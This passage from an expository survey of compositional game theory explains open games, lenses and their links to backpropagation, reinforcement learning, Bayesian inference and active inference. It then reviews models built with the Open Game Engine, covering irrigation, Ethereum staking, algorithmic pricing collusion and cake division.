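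Hedges's proof doesn't establish that limits, the dual construction, always exist in his category. A limit would have to combine goals by accepting only what every goal accepts, and the result can depend on whether the goals are combined before or after translation. Suppose Ann will accept only a Thai restaurant and Ben only an Italian one. No restaurant suits both, so their combined goal accepts nothing. But if a lens first replaces the name of each restaurant with "eat out", both friends accept "eat out", and so does their combined goal. The two results agree if the translation never gives two options the same name.

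Hedges wants these constructions so that he can build games the way people already build neural networks. He says he has no serious examples yet of selection functions that use option-dependent outcomes. His theorem proves that goals can be combined in many ways, but not that a group of people would want any of the results.

### Coalitions, bargaining and communication

A critic may say that this leaves out the talking, bargaining and agreements that make a family or a trade union a group. In the Nash product, each player takes everyone else's choice as given, so the players' failure to act together is hardly surprising.

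The framework does allow a modeller to describe players who act together. In Capucci and colleagues' definition, an open game with agency can have any selection function on its joint strategies, and this doesn't have to be a Nash product. For example, the modeller can list which groups of players are able to coordinate, and accept a profile only if no group on the list can change its members' moves together in a way that makes each of them better off. Different lists give different results for the same players and payoffs:

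| Who can change moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Two managers of one shop |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | (D, D) | (A, A) and (B, B) |
| Each player alone, or both together | None | (B, B) |
| Only both together | (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) | (B, B) |

The first row is Nash equilibrium. Allowing joint changes as well solves the managers' problem, because they can now move together from (A, A) to (B, B). It doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because the players would leave mutual defection together, but each would then abandon mutual cooperation alone. In the last row, neither player can change alone, so cooperation is acceptable, but so are the two profiles in which one player exploits the other.

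A modeller can also describe the result of bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each without an agreement, the product is (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The other two profiles leave one player worse off, so that player would refuse them. The bargainers therefore cooperate. The product is a utility function for the group, but it depends on what the players would get without an agreement.

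These rules use the members' payoffs, but they don't follow from the members' goals alone. Two players can each aim to maximise their own payoff whether or not they can coordinate or bargain, so the modeller has to specify which groups can act together, or the bargaining rule.

The modeller could instead add the negotiation to the game as further moves, without changing the players' goals. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma can first sign a contract that imposes the charge of 2 on defection. The contract takes effect only if both sign. If they do, they will cooperate and get 2 each. Otherwise they will both defect and get 1 each. Each player is willing to sign if the other does. But if the other doesn't sign, signing makes no difference, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to sign. The players' goals explain why an agreement is possible, but they don't guarantee one. The explanation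 also relies on someone outside the game to collect the charge. If the players only promise to cooperate, their payoffs don't change and each still does better by defecting.

Conditional promises are harder to model. Each player might say "I will cooperate if you do", but in an ordinary open game two players can't both observe the other's move before choosing. In the second half of *The game semantics of game theory*, Hedges builds a version that allows this. Each player starts with no information about the other's move, and both keep updating their moves until nothing changes. In his example, a variant of matching pennies, the game can deadlock, with each player waiting for the other to move first. Two players who are willing to cooperate, but only after seeing the other do so, would deadlock in the same way.

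## Do learning and inference compose better than strategic choice?

Neural networks, reinforcement learners and Bayesian reasoners share the two-way structure of games, and modellers can join their parts with the same rules for lenses and optics. But learning composes more easily than strategic choice, in large part because its backward pass has to carry less information. A network needs a single number to adjust one of its weights, while a player needs the payoff of every alternative to find a best response.

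### Backpropagation as a lens

A neural network is a chain of simple functions with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight.

Take a stage that multiplies its input x by a weight p. As a parametrised lens, its forward function returns px. Its backward function receives a response r, the rate at which the loss changes with the stage's output, and returns two numbers:

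- xr, the rate at which the loss changes with p, which goes to the optimiser
- pr, the rate at which the loss changes with x, which goes back to the previous stage

Suppose the input is 2 and two such stages have weights p = 3 and q = 0.5. The forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2. The second stage sends 6 × (−2) = −12 to the optimiser and 0.5 × (−2) = −1 back to the first stage, which sends 2 × (−1) = −2 to the optimiser. Both rates sent to the optimiser are negative, so a small increase in either weight reduces the loss. Subtracting 0.01 times each rate from its weight gives p = 3.02 and q = 0.62, and the output rises from 3 to about 3.74.

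By the chain rule, joining the two lenses gives the same rates as differentiating the whole expression qpx. Capucci points out that training uses only the loss's rate of change at the current output, never the value of the loss.

### Two learners or one

The two branches of the shop show what this means for composition. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second branches choose system B. The shop earns 1 if both use A, 2 if both use B and nothing otherwise, so its expected earnings are

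(1 − a)(1 − b) + 2ab

These earnings change with a at the rate 3b − 1 and with b at the rate 3a − 1. Suppose two managers each adjust their own probability in the direction that raises the earnings. If both start at 0.2, both rates are −0.4, so the managers move towards A. If both start at 0.5, both rates are 0.5, so they move towards B.

An owner who adjusts both probabilities by the managers' method receives the same two rates and makes the same changes. Putting one person in charge of both branches removed the bad equilibrium (A, A) for maximisers, but it makes no difference for gradient learners. An owner who starts at 0.2 gets stuck at (A, A), as the managers do.

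Capucci's paper states that the gradient for a pair of parameters contains exactly the same information as the two separate gradients, so splitting a learner in two loses no information. But a payoff table for a pair of choices contains more information than the two players' separate views of it. In this example, each manager's view at (A, A) contains the payoffs 1 and 0 but not the 2 that the shop would earn at (B, B). Capucci traces many of the interesting phenomena of non-cooperative games to this loss of information.

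Gradient learners therefore compose better partly because even a single learner ignores distant alternatives, but they also have to share a loss to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learners who each follow the gradient of their own payoff both drift towards defection, while one learner who follows the gradient of the total payoff drifts towards cooperation. Some machine-learning systems contain networks with opposed aims, such as one that produces fake images and another that tries to detect them. Capucci cites work by Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar that combines the networks' feedback in a different way, so that they behave like competitors, which suits this kind of training better.

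### The players' reasoning inside the game

Capucci calls his new version of open games "diegetic", a term from film studies for what belongs to the world of the story, as dialogue does and a voice-over does not. In the earlier theory, open games with agency, the arena carries moves and payoffs, but the players compare their options outside it. Capucci, who helped create that theory, regards this as a serious flaw. In that theory, an agent should be a process attached to the top of the arena, like the optimiser of a neural network, but the players' preferences are only labels on the arena's parameters.

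In a diegetic open game, the backward pass carries whole payoff functions instead of single payoffs. Suppose a stage has the play function P, the current strategy is σ and the current observation is x. When a payoff function u arrives from later in the game, the stage returns two new functions:

- u₁(σ′) = u(P(σ′, x)), which goes to the player
- u₂(x′) = u(P(σ, x′)), which goes back to earlier stages

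The player's function gives the payoff of every strategy in the current situation. The other function gives earlier players the payoff of every x′ they might produce, given this player's strategy. The modeller no longer has to specify a coplay function, because the play function determines it, just as a function determines the derivatives that backpropagation uses.

When several players share a payoff table, a lens that Capucci calls the Nashator splits it between them. For two players whose current choices are x and y, it turns a table u into the functions u(−, y) and u(x, −), each of which lets only one choice vary. Another lens for each player applies that player's selection function and returns a set of acceptable strategies. Together, these steps have the same effect as the Nash product.

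The two food trucks show the result. Here each driver maximises earnings.

| Current sites | First driver would choose | Second driver would choose | Profile returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | B | B | (B, B) |
| (A, B) | A | B | (A, B) |
| (B, A) | B | A | (B, A) |
| (B, B) | A | A | (A, A) |

Capucci proves that for any game in normal form, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to the set that the system returns for that profile. In this example, the equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A). The table also shows that if both drivers start at (A, A) and act on their conclusions at the same time, they both move to B, then both move back to A, and so on forever. Building the players' reasoning into the game produces a dynamic process that need not reach an equilibrium.

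The payoff function at the end of the game can also measure regret, the difference between what a player could have earned and what they did earn. At (A, A), the first driver would receive 0 for staying and 0.5 for moving. Capucci prefers this version because it resembles a derivative, which also measures changes from the current position. The resemblance extends to most of the other parts:

| Game | Gradient learner |
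|---|---|
| Strategies | Weights |
| Payoff functions | Rates of change of the loss |
| Coplay calculated from play | Derivatives passed backwards |
| Selection function | Rule that picks the direction of steepest change |
| Set of possible new strategies | Direction in which to move the weights |

The modeller determines whether two decisions belong to rivals or to a coalition by choosing where to use the Nashator. Without it, the two players receive the whole table and can compare joint changes. Capucci observes that a modeller can always use the Nashator to break up a coalition, but has no similarly standard way to form one, because its members must first agree on how to share the payoff.

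Capucci acknowledges that the simple version of the theory fixes one set of payoffs for the entire game, usually a list with one number per player, so a component built for two players doesn't fit into a game with three. He says a more elaborate version avoids this. He also leaves to later work a general method for deriving the equilibria of a composite diegetic game from those of its parts.

### Reinforcement learning

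A reinforcement learner tries to earn as much reward as possible over time, usually without knowing in advance how its environment works. Its methods grew out of dynamic programming, where the environment is known. A policy specifies an action for each state of the environment, and a value function V estimates how much reward will follow from each state under that policy.

One step under a fixed policy is the lens described earlier, with v(s) as the next state, p(s) as the reward and β as the discount factor. A value function is also a lens, from (S, ℝ) to (1, 1), because it assigns a number to each state. Placing the one-step lens in front of it gives a new value function:

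V′(s) = p(s) + βV(v(s))

This is value improvement, a basic operation of dynamic programming. In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) build on their earlier proof that value improvement amounts to composition with an optic. An optic is needed when rewards and next states are random, because its memory can store the reward until the backward pass.

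Repeating the composition improves the estimate. Suppose a shop earns 10 a day, its state never changes, and β = 0.9. An initial estimate of 0 becomes 10, then 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, then 27.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimates approach 100, the only solution of V = 10 + 0.9V. The same argument works for any finite number of states when β is below 1.

Dynamic programming has a second operation, policy improvement, which changes the policy to choose the action with the best consequences in each state. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that composition with an optic can't produce this operation. For example, suppose one action leads to a state worth 50 and another to a state worth 80. The learner needs both values to compare the actions, but a single run of the lens reaches only one next state and receives only that state's value. Policy evaluation composes easily,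 but composition becomes difficult when the learner has to compare alternatives, as it does in games.

A learner that doesn't know its environment has to work from samples. One such method, SARSA, keeps a table Q with an estimate for each state-action pair. It is named after the sample it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Suppose the table gives 5 for the current pair and 20 for the next pair, and the reward is 3. With β = 0.9, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for the current pair is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 21 = 6.6.

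The update changes only one entry in the table, so it doesn't fit the earlier pattern, in which composition replaces the whole value function. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto instead use a lens to compute a target for that entry, and a separate rule applies the change. The lens can do this because SARSA uses the estimate for only one next action. Q-learning, a related method, uses the highest estimate among all the next actions, whichever one the agent takes. If that estimate is 30, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and the new estimate is 7.5. This target again depends on a comparison, so it lacks the simple form of SARSA's target.

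A lens describes one forward pass and one backward pass, but learning requires many. To repeat a lens that sends out elements of X and gets back elements of X′, the modeller adds three things:

- a set M of possible memories
- an initial memory m₀ and an initial input x₀
- a function i, which takes the current memory and the latest response and returns a new memory and the next input

If k gives the response to each input, the process runs as follows:

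(m₁, x₁) = i(m₀, k(x₀)), (m₂, x₂) = i(m₁, k(x₁)), and so on.

For a learner, the input is its current table or weights, the response is a correction, and i applies it. The environment has a similar form, with a memory that holds the state of the world. A complete SARSA learner joins both loops. The learner's lens turns its table into a policy on the way forward, an agent acts on the policy in the environment, and the lens turns the resulting sample into a target on the way back. Learning from a recorded dataset has the same structure, except that the environment ignores the agent's actions.

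Dynamic programming, methods that average over many trials, and deep reinforcement learning all fit this description, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto take as strong evidence for their approach. It is good evidence that the language is general. But describing an algorithm in it doesn't prove that the algorithm will learn anything, and they leave a version that guarantees convergence to later work. They also treat only single learners. When several learn together, each one's environment includes the others and changes as they learn.

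### Inferring causes in stages

Bayesian inference works backwards from an observation to its likely causes. Suppose x influences y, y influences z, and an observer sees only z. The observer has a prior for x and wants the posterior given z.

Let φ be the random process from x to y, and ψ the random process from y to z. Write φ†_π for the process that takes an observed y and returns the posterior for x, given the prior π. The chain rule for posteriors is

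(ψ∘φ)†_π = φ†_π ∘ ψ†_π′

where π′ is the distribution of y that results from running the prior π through φ. To infer x from z, an observer can therefore infer y from z, then infer x from y.

For example, let x, y and z each be 0 or 1. The prior probability that x = 1 is ½. The probability that y = 1 is 0.9 if x = 1 and 0.2 if x = 0. The probability that z = 1 is 0.8 if y = 1 and 0.1 if y = 0. Suppose the observer sees z = 1.

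The direct route ignores y. If x = 1, the probability that z = 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If x = 0, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Bayes' rule gives

P(x = 1 | z = 1) = (½ × 0.73) / (½ × 0.73 + ½ × 0.24) = 0.365/0.485 ≈ 0.753

The staged route has four steps:

1. Run the prior forward. The probability that y = 1 is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55.
2. Infer y from z. P(y = 1 | z = 1) = (0.55 × 0.8)/0.485 ≈ 0.907.
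3. Infer x from each possible y. P(x = 1 | y = 1) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.818, and P(x = 1 | y = 0) = 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.111.
4. Combine the results. 0.907 × 0.818 + 0.093 × 0.111 ≈ 0.753.

The forward step matters because the final answer would be about 0.740 if the second step used a prior of ½ for y instead of 0.55. Backpropagation also depends on its forward pass, since each stage needs the input it received there. In a neural network that input is a particular number, while in Bayesian inference it is a whole probability distribution.

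*Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2022) proves the chain rule in general. It defines a Bayesian lens, whose forward part makes predictions and whose backward part takes a prior and an observation and returns an updated belief. If two lenses each compute exact posteriors, the backward part of the joined lens is the posterior for the whole process. With a finite number of possibilities, the two sides of the rule are equal for every observation with positive probability. With continuous quantities, posteriors may not exist, and when they do, the two sides may differ on a set of observations with probability zero.

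In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges says he conjectured the rule in 2019 while talking to Smithe, who proved it a few months later. Hedges doubts that it was new, since a few people already knew it, but he and Smithe couldn't find it written down in any one place. He had assumed that probabilistic programming languages already used it, and was surprised to find that they instead compute posteriors for a whole program at once.

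Parallel composition is less accurate. When two Bayesian lenses are side by side, Smithe gives each one only its own part of the prior, which discards any dependence between the two causes. Suppose two hidden switches are always in the same position, on or off with equal probability, and each has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. If both sensors read "on", the probability that both switches are on is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988. Two lenses in parallel instead give each switch a probability of 0.9 of being on. Together they give a probability of 0.18 that the switches are in different positions, although the prior rules this out. Exact inference therefore composes in sequence, but it composes in parallel only if the causes are independent under the prior.

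### Learning to infer

Exact posteriors are usually too expensive to compute when there are many possibilities. A common alternative is variational inference, in which a learner picks an adjustable formula for the posterior and tunes its parameters. The loss is often the KL divergence, a measure of how far the approximation is from the true posterior. For a given observation, it equals

Σ P(x) log(P(x)/P′(x))

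where P is the true posterior, P′ is the approximation and the sum runs over every x. It is zero only if the two agree wherever P is positive.

To train the stages separately, each one needs a context, and Smithe's definition comes from open games. The context consists of a prior and a continuation k, which describes how the world turns a stage's predictions into the observations it receives. Suppose φ has an approximate posterior with parameters p, and ψ has one with parameters q. If k is the continuation for both stages together, the continuation for φ alone takes three steps:

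1. Run the predicted distribution of y forward through ψ.
2. Apply k to get the distribution of observations of z.
3. Run these back through the approximate posterior for ψ, using the current q.

In an open game, the first player's continuation comes from the second game in the same way. But Hedges points out that in inference, the best p depends on q while the best q doesn't depend on p, because the prior for ψ comes from running π through the fixed process φ. A learner can therefore train q until it settles and then train p. Hedges says it is easy to prove that this reaches the correct posterior for the whole process.

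In a game, each player's context depends on the other's strategy. Fixed predictors remove this circular dependence because the learner's adjustments cannot change what passes forward.

Hedges and Smithe conjecture that training also works if p and q change at the same time, which would allow different processors to train different stages. A small example makes this plausible. Suppose the observation in the earlier chain of x, y and z is always z = 1, and the approximation for φ is a single number t, the probability that x = 1 whatever y is. If the untrained approximation for ψ gives y = 1 a probability of 0.5, the best t is 0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.111 ≈ 0.465. As ψ's approximation improves towards 0.907, the best t rises to 0.753. The best t for the first stage stops changing once the second stage has learned. A general proof would also have to deal with noisy samples and with neural networks,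 whose training can be erratic.

### Learning to predict as well

Hedges calls the process above passive inference because the learner takes its predictors as given. In active inference, as he uses the term here, it learns the predictors and posteriors at the same time. Every change to φ then changes the prior for ψ, so each stage's task depends on the other's parameters, as in a game.

Hedges and Smithe think compositionality fails in this case. They expect that a learner built from separately trained parts can fail to reach true beliefs, even if its environment never changes. In the CyberCat Institute post, Hedges calls this a "negative conjecture" and suspects it happens because one stage's posterior depends nonlinearly on the other's predictions.

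Learned predictors can fit the evidence without being true. In the example, z = 1 with probability 0.485. A learner who sees only z might conclude that y = 1 with probability 0.485 whatever x is, and that z always equals y. This model predicts the frequency of z perfectly, but it implies that z gives no information about x. After seeing z = 1, the learner would still believe that x = 1 with probability ½ instead of the correct 0.753. A single system trained as a whole could make the same mistake, so the example doesn't support the conjecture. Supporting it would require a case where joint training succeeds and separate training of the parts fails.

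Hedges sees hope in this failure. He suggests that if the whole doesn't behave like the sum of its parts, the interaction between the parts could be the source of intelligence and creativity. He admits that nothing is known yet about how such a system would learn. He thinks a combination of variational inference, deep networks and reinforcement learning is the only plausible route to artificial general intelligence, though he says none of his collaborators is as optimistic. His more immediate plan was to build small prototypes, beginning with passive inference.

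Separate training raises another problem, which appears in what Smithe calls statistical games. These are Bayesian lenses with a fitness function that scores the lens in each context. A composite's score is defined as the sum of its parts' scores, each in its own context, so the scores compose. But one part's context may depend on another part's settings, so a change that raises one part's score can lower another's by more, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. Training each part to maximise its own score therefore doesn't guarantee the highest total.

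### Agents that manage agents

"Active inference" is also the name of a broader theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. The agent can revise its beliefs or change the world to fit them. In this theory, the prediction "my arm will rise" acts as a command to the muscles.

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) sketches a mathematical language for agents of this kind. It is an extended abstract announcing work in progress and contains mostly definitions and examples. Each agent has an interface, which lists its possible outputs and, for each output, the inputs it might then receive. Smithe writes the interface as a polynomial with one term for each output, where the exponent is the number of inputs possible after that output. If an animal could see any of 1,000 images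 with its eyes open and only darkness with them shut, its interface would be y¹⁰⁰⁰ + y. An ordinary lens can't express this dependence of inputs on outputs, because its set of possible inputs is the same after every output.

An agent in this theory has a generative model and a controller. The model predicts how observations will follow from actions. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the model's states, updates it after each observation and chooses the next action. Connecting the two leaves no open wires, so the agent can simulate the future without acting in the world.

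A manager is an agent that contains other agents. Suppose a shop's manager is in charge of two branch agents. The manager receives one observation from outside, such as the shop's total earnings, and sends each branch a separate signal. It then takes the branches' actions into account when it updates its beliefs and chooses an action for the whole shop. From outside, the shop has a single interface, with one stream of observations and one stream of actions. Smithe says that a computer could in principle assemble such a hierarchy automatically, with any number of levels.

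He also proposes writing agents' goals as logical formulas, which a manager could pass to its subordinates, and formally checking that the agents' plans respect safety constraints. Whether an agent satisfies a formula can depend on the agent's surroundings.

The hierarchy gives a group a single interface and a single policy, but the policy comes from the manager. Smithe's construction describes how to attach a manager to its subordinates, but not how to derive the manager's goals from theirs. The modeller has to choose those goals, which is the same choice they face when putting two branches under one owner.

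### When a group behaves like one agent

Some researchers in active inference think that a group without a manager can also be an agent. In their theory, a system counts as an agent if it maintains a Markov blanket, a boundary made of sensory and active states. Once these states are known, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other. A group could have its own blanket, just as a body has one even though each of its cells does too.

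*As One and Many* (2024; published in *Entropy* in 2025) examines how such a group's model of the world relates to its members' models. It simulates a group that repeatedly chooses one of three slot machines. One machine gives the preferred outcome with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.2, and the members already know these odds. A sensory agent passes each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, who vote for a machine. An active agent then picks each machine with probability equal to its share of the votes.

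The researchers recorded only what the group observed and what it did, then estimated which single agent would behave the same way. They focused on action precision, a number that is higher for agents who choose their preferred option more reliably. Their method recovered the precision of simulated agents well when it was between 0 and 1. Above 1, the agents behaved so regularly that different values were hard to tell apart.

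| Members and voting rule | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members | The same as each member's |
| Members with different precision | Rises with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
| The machine with the most votes always wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Members with different preferences | Much lower |

The result for identical members follows from the voting rule. If every member has a 60% chance of voting for the best machine, the group also has a 60% chance of choosing it. But under majority voting with two options, three members who are each right 60% of the time produce the right choice 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, and 101 such members do so about 98% of the time. How decisive the group is therefore depends on how the modeller combines its members' votes.

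The last row of the table is the most relevant to group goals. Members who each choose reliably but want different things produce a group that looks like one careless agent, so someone who saw only the group's behaviour could mistake a conflict of goals for noise. *As One and Many* mentions a similar ambiguity, in which an agent that doesn't care about the outcome behaves like one with very low precision.

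The researchers built the group's boundary into the simulation and assumed that a single agent's model would describe the group, so the study doesn't test whether the group is an agent. They recommend the method for any group with a clear boundary, informative behaviour and a suitable candidate model. The simulated members vote without reasoning about one another's votes. If they voted strategically, each member's best vote would depend on how the others voted, and describing the group would again require finding an equilibrium.

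## What has been modelled with open games, and what did the models show?

Published open-game models cover irrigation channels, a blockchain protocol, competing sellers and the division of a cake. Most of them run on the Open Game Engine, open-source software developed by the CyberCat Institute that extends the programming language Haskell with a small language for writing games. According to the institute's *Open Game Engine*, the Ethereum Foundation has funded the engine's use on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

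### What the engine does

A user describes each component of a game with five entries:

- **inputs**: what the component observes
- **outputs**: the moves or results it sends forward
- **returns**: the payoff it receives for them
- **feedback**: what it passes back to earlier components
- **operation**: what happens inside, which can be a player's decision, a calculation or another open game

The first four are the sets X, Y, R and S of an open game. The operation can itself be an open game, so a user can write a component once and use it in several places.

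To analyse a game, the user supplies a context and a strategy for every decision. The engine calculates each player's payoff and compares it with what the alternatives would have earned. For each decision, it returns the player's name, what the player could and couldn't see, the payoff, the best available move and that move's payoff. In the published theory, the result is only a yes or no. The CyberCat Institute says this fuller record is probably the engine's largest departure from the theory.

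The engine needs a complete strategy profile as input, so it can't find an equilibrium by itself. To find one, a user has to try profiles one after another or attach a learning procedure.

*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) includes several sessions with the engine, using an example from village irrigation in Nepal. Three farmers along a channel take water in turn, starting from 10 units. A farmer who opens the gate slightly gets 2 units, and one who floods the field gets 5 if enough is left. When all three open their gates slightly, the engine lists all three as able to gain by changing, because each could get 5 units instead of 2. When all three flood their fields, it returns an empty list, which means the profile is an equilibrium. The list is also empty if only the first two flood, since they leave nothing for the third.

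Frey and colleagues then add a monitor, who can work at a cost of 1 or shirk and earn nothing. A working monitor collects 20% of each farmer's water, and a farmer caught flooding loses a further 70%. A restrained farmer keeps 1.6 units and a flooding farmer at most 0.5, so farmers do better by showing restraint. The monitor collects 20% of 6 units, or 1.2, which leaves 0.2 after the cost of working. The engine confirms that a working monitor and three restrained farmers are in equilibrium.

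After trying various combinations of incentives, Frey and colleagues concluded that sustaining equal sharing required several at once. They point out that this holds only for one season, whereas real farmers meet every year. The exercise also shows that modular descriptions are easier to change. Adding the monitor to a payoff table doubles the number of outcomes from 8 to 16. Changing the cost of monitoring then means revising 8 of those outcomes in the table, but only one number in the open game.

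### A staking protocol

The most detailed published example is a simplified version of Ethereum's staking protocol, described in CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022). A blockchain is a shared record to which participants add blocks of transactions. When two blocks compete for the same place, the participants need a way to agree on which one counts. In this model, a proposer adds blocks and two validators vote on them. One round, called an episode, has four steps:

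1. The proposer sees the existing chain and decides whether to add a block, and where.
2. Each validator sees the old and new chains and votes for the block that should be the latest.
3. A function finds the head of the chain, the block at the end of the path with the most votes.
4. Payment functions reward the proposer and validators of the previous episode if their choices lie on the path to that head.

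The current players therefore receive their payoffs only in the next episode. An open game can represent this easily, because a continuation supplies the payoffs from outside. The modeller analyses one episode by specifying the chain at its start and a function that computes the later rewards.

The model reuses one validator component for both voters and one payment component for both their accounts. The two voters form a larger component that outputs each validator's name and vote. A modeller can change how validators receive payments, or add more validators, without rewriting the rest of the episode.

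In the first test, the chain has no competing blocks, the proposer builds on the head of the chain, and both validators vote for the new block. With a reward of 2 for every role, the engine finds that no player gains by changing strategy, so honest behaviour is an equilibrium.

The second test concerns a reorganisation attack, in which the previous proposer holds back a block and releases it after the current, honest proposer has added one. The modeller reuses the episode and adds one input for the late block and one step that merges it into the chain. The validators now see two candidate blocks without votes, the honest block 4 and the late block 5.

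| What the validators do | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Both vote for the honest block | Yes |
| Both vote for the attacker's block | Yes |
| Each picks one of the two at random | No |

The second row shows the weakness, because if each validator expects the other to follow the attacker, neither gains by voting for the honest block. The Institute explains the third row by saying that random votes may contradict each other and earn nothing, but this can't be the whole explanation. Random choices can also fail to match in Ann and Ben's meeting game, yet it is an equilibrium for both to toss a fair coin, since each does equally well at the station or the park when the other is tossing. The staking payoffs must also treat the two blocks differently, perhaps in how the protocol settles ties.

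The model reproduced a problem that other researchers had already described in an earlier version of the protocol. It leaves out the attacker's decision to delay a block. The modeller inserts the late block by hand, so the test shows that validators may follow an attack, but not that delaying a block is profitable. The Institute made this simplification because the engine does not represent time, and choosing when to send a message changes who knows what at each later step.

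### Learning to set prices

Sellers increasingly let software choose their prices, and economists worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested whether programs that had learned to do this would still keep prices high against a different rival. The CyberCat Institute says Zahn and Eschenbaum built the software for this work from the Open Game Engine and RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning.

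In the simulation, two Q-learning programs repeatedly choose from 20 prices, and each remembers both prices from the previous period. Eschenbaum and colleagues measured the result with a collusion index:

M = (π − πᴺ) / (πᶜ − πᴺ)

Here π is the firms' average profit, πᴺ is their profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and πᶜ is their profit when they maximise their combined profit. The index is 0 for ordinary competition and 1 for perfect collusion.

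Programs that had trained together, for more than two million rounds on average, reached an index between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then paired programs from separate training runs. When costs stayed the same, collusion disappeared and average profits fell to about the Nash level. When the new rival had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average. Each original pair had learned its own way of punishing a price cut and returning to high prices, and a program from another pair didn't follow the same pattern. Further learning could restore collusion, but so slowly that the researchers thought it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

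Collusion was more robust when each program received only its own previous price as input. The programs then learned simpler patterns, which in some cost settings worked as well with new opponents as with the ones they had trained against. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing programs.

In 2025 the Institute adapted the engine for a six-month pilot project with a major airline. In this version, a decision passes the player's payoff out through its top port instead of returning an equilibrium check. An optimiser outside the game receives the payoff, adjusts the strategy to raise it and runs the game again. Keeping the optimiser separate also let the developers use faster programming techniques. Speed mattered because a first attempt at such calculations in 2019 had badly strained the programmer's computer.

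A strategy in the airline model is a policy for changing a ticket's price over time. The developers describe two ways to use the model. They can fix one airline's policy and let the other learn its best response, with strong guarantees that learning will converge. They can also let both airlines learn at once, which has few guarantees, although the CyberCat Institute reports that it usually works well in practice.

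Neither of the Institute's two posts about the pilot includes measured results, such as revenue, forecasting accuracy or running time. CyberCat Institute's *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025) ends by inviting pricing experts to get in touch. The argument for a compositional model is that each flight is a separate pricing problem, but connecting flights and airlines that compete on many routes link these problems. The developers expect their method to outperform traditional modelling in this market, but they have published no comparison.

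### Sharing a cake

"I cut, you choose" is a fair way for two people to share a cake. The chooser will take the larger piece, so the cutter does best by making the pieces equal. Jansma (2023), in *A Compositional Game to Fairly Divide Homogeneous Cake*, studied how more players share a cake by repeating this game. The cake is the same throughout, so the players care only about the size of their pieces.

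In the simplest version, the first player cuts and the second chooses. The first keeps what is left, and the second cuts the chosen piece for the third player, and so on. Every cutter ends up with the smaller of two pieces, so every cutter cuts in half. With six players, the shares are:

| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cake | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

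Jansma measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. At this equilibrium, the coefficient is about 0.5 for six players, comparable to income inequality in the most unequal countries, and roughly 1 − 3/n when the number of players n is large. If welfare is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a central planner who divided the cake equally would achieve about n/3 times the welfare of the equilibrium.

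Jansma's repair is the Biggest Player rule. After each round, whoever holds the larger of the two pieces must cut it for the next player. If the pieces are equal, the previous cutter cuts again. With three players, the first player's options include:

| First cut | Piece the second player takes | First player's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 2/3 | Either | 1/3 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
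| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Either | 0.25 |

In the second row, the first player is left with 0.6 and must halve it for the third player. In the third row, the second player takes 0.7 and halves it, keeping 0.35. The first player therefore does best by cutting off one third.

The same reasoning extends to any number of players. If the game is fair for n players, the first cutter among n + 1 players should cut off a share of 1/(n + 1), because the rest will then be divided fairly. A game with n players takes n − 1 cuts and gives each player one equal piece, and only two players have to interact at a time.

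The rule is less fair when cuts are imprecise. With three players, if the smaller piece is 0.01 too large, the second player takes it and the other two each lose 0.005. If it is 0.01 too small, the second player takes the larger piece and the cutter alone loses 0.01. A cutter therefore loses less by making the smaller piece slightly too large than slightly too small, but it is still better to be the chooser.

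The fair division also depends on all players valuing the cake the same way. If some prefer the icing and others the fruit, a known theorem rules out any finite procedure that uses only n − 1 cuts and guarantees each of n players a fair share in one piece, when n is three or more.

Jansma built both versions in the Open Game Engine from separate components for choosing and cutting. Jansma used the engine to confirm that in the simple version repeated halving is an equilibrium but offering the next player an equal share is not, and that the Biggest Player rule has a fair equilibrium.

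Each round of the simple version is fair on its own, since the cutter and the chooser hold equal pieces immediately after the cut. The inequality arises because only the chooser has to share again. The components and the way they are joined determine every share exactly, so this is not an emergent effect in Hedges's sense. A compositional theory lets a modeller calculate what the whole will do, but the whole can still lack a desirable property that each part has. The repair changed only who cuts next.

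### Tokens and shared resources

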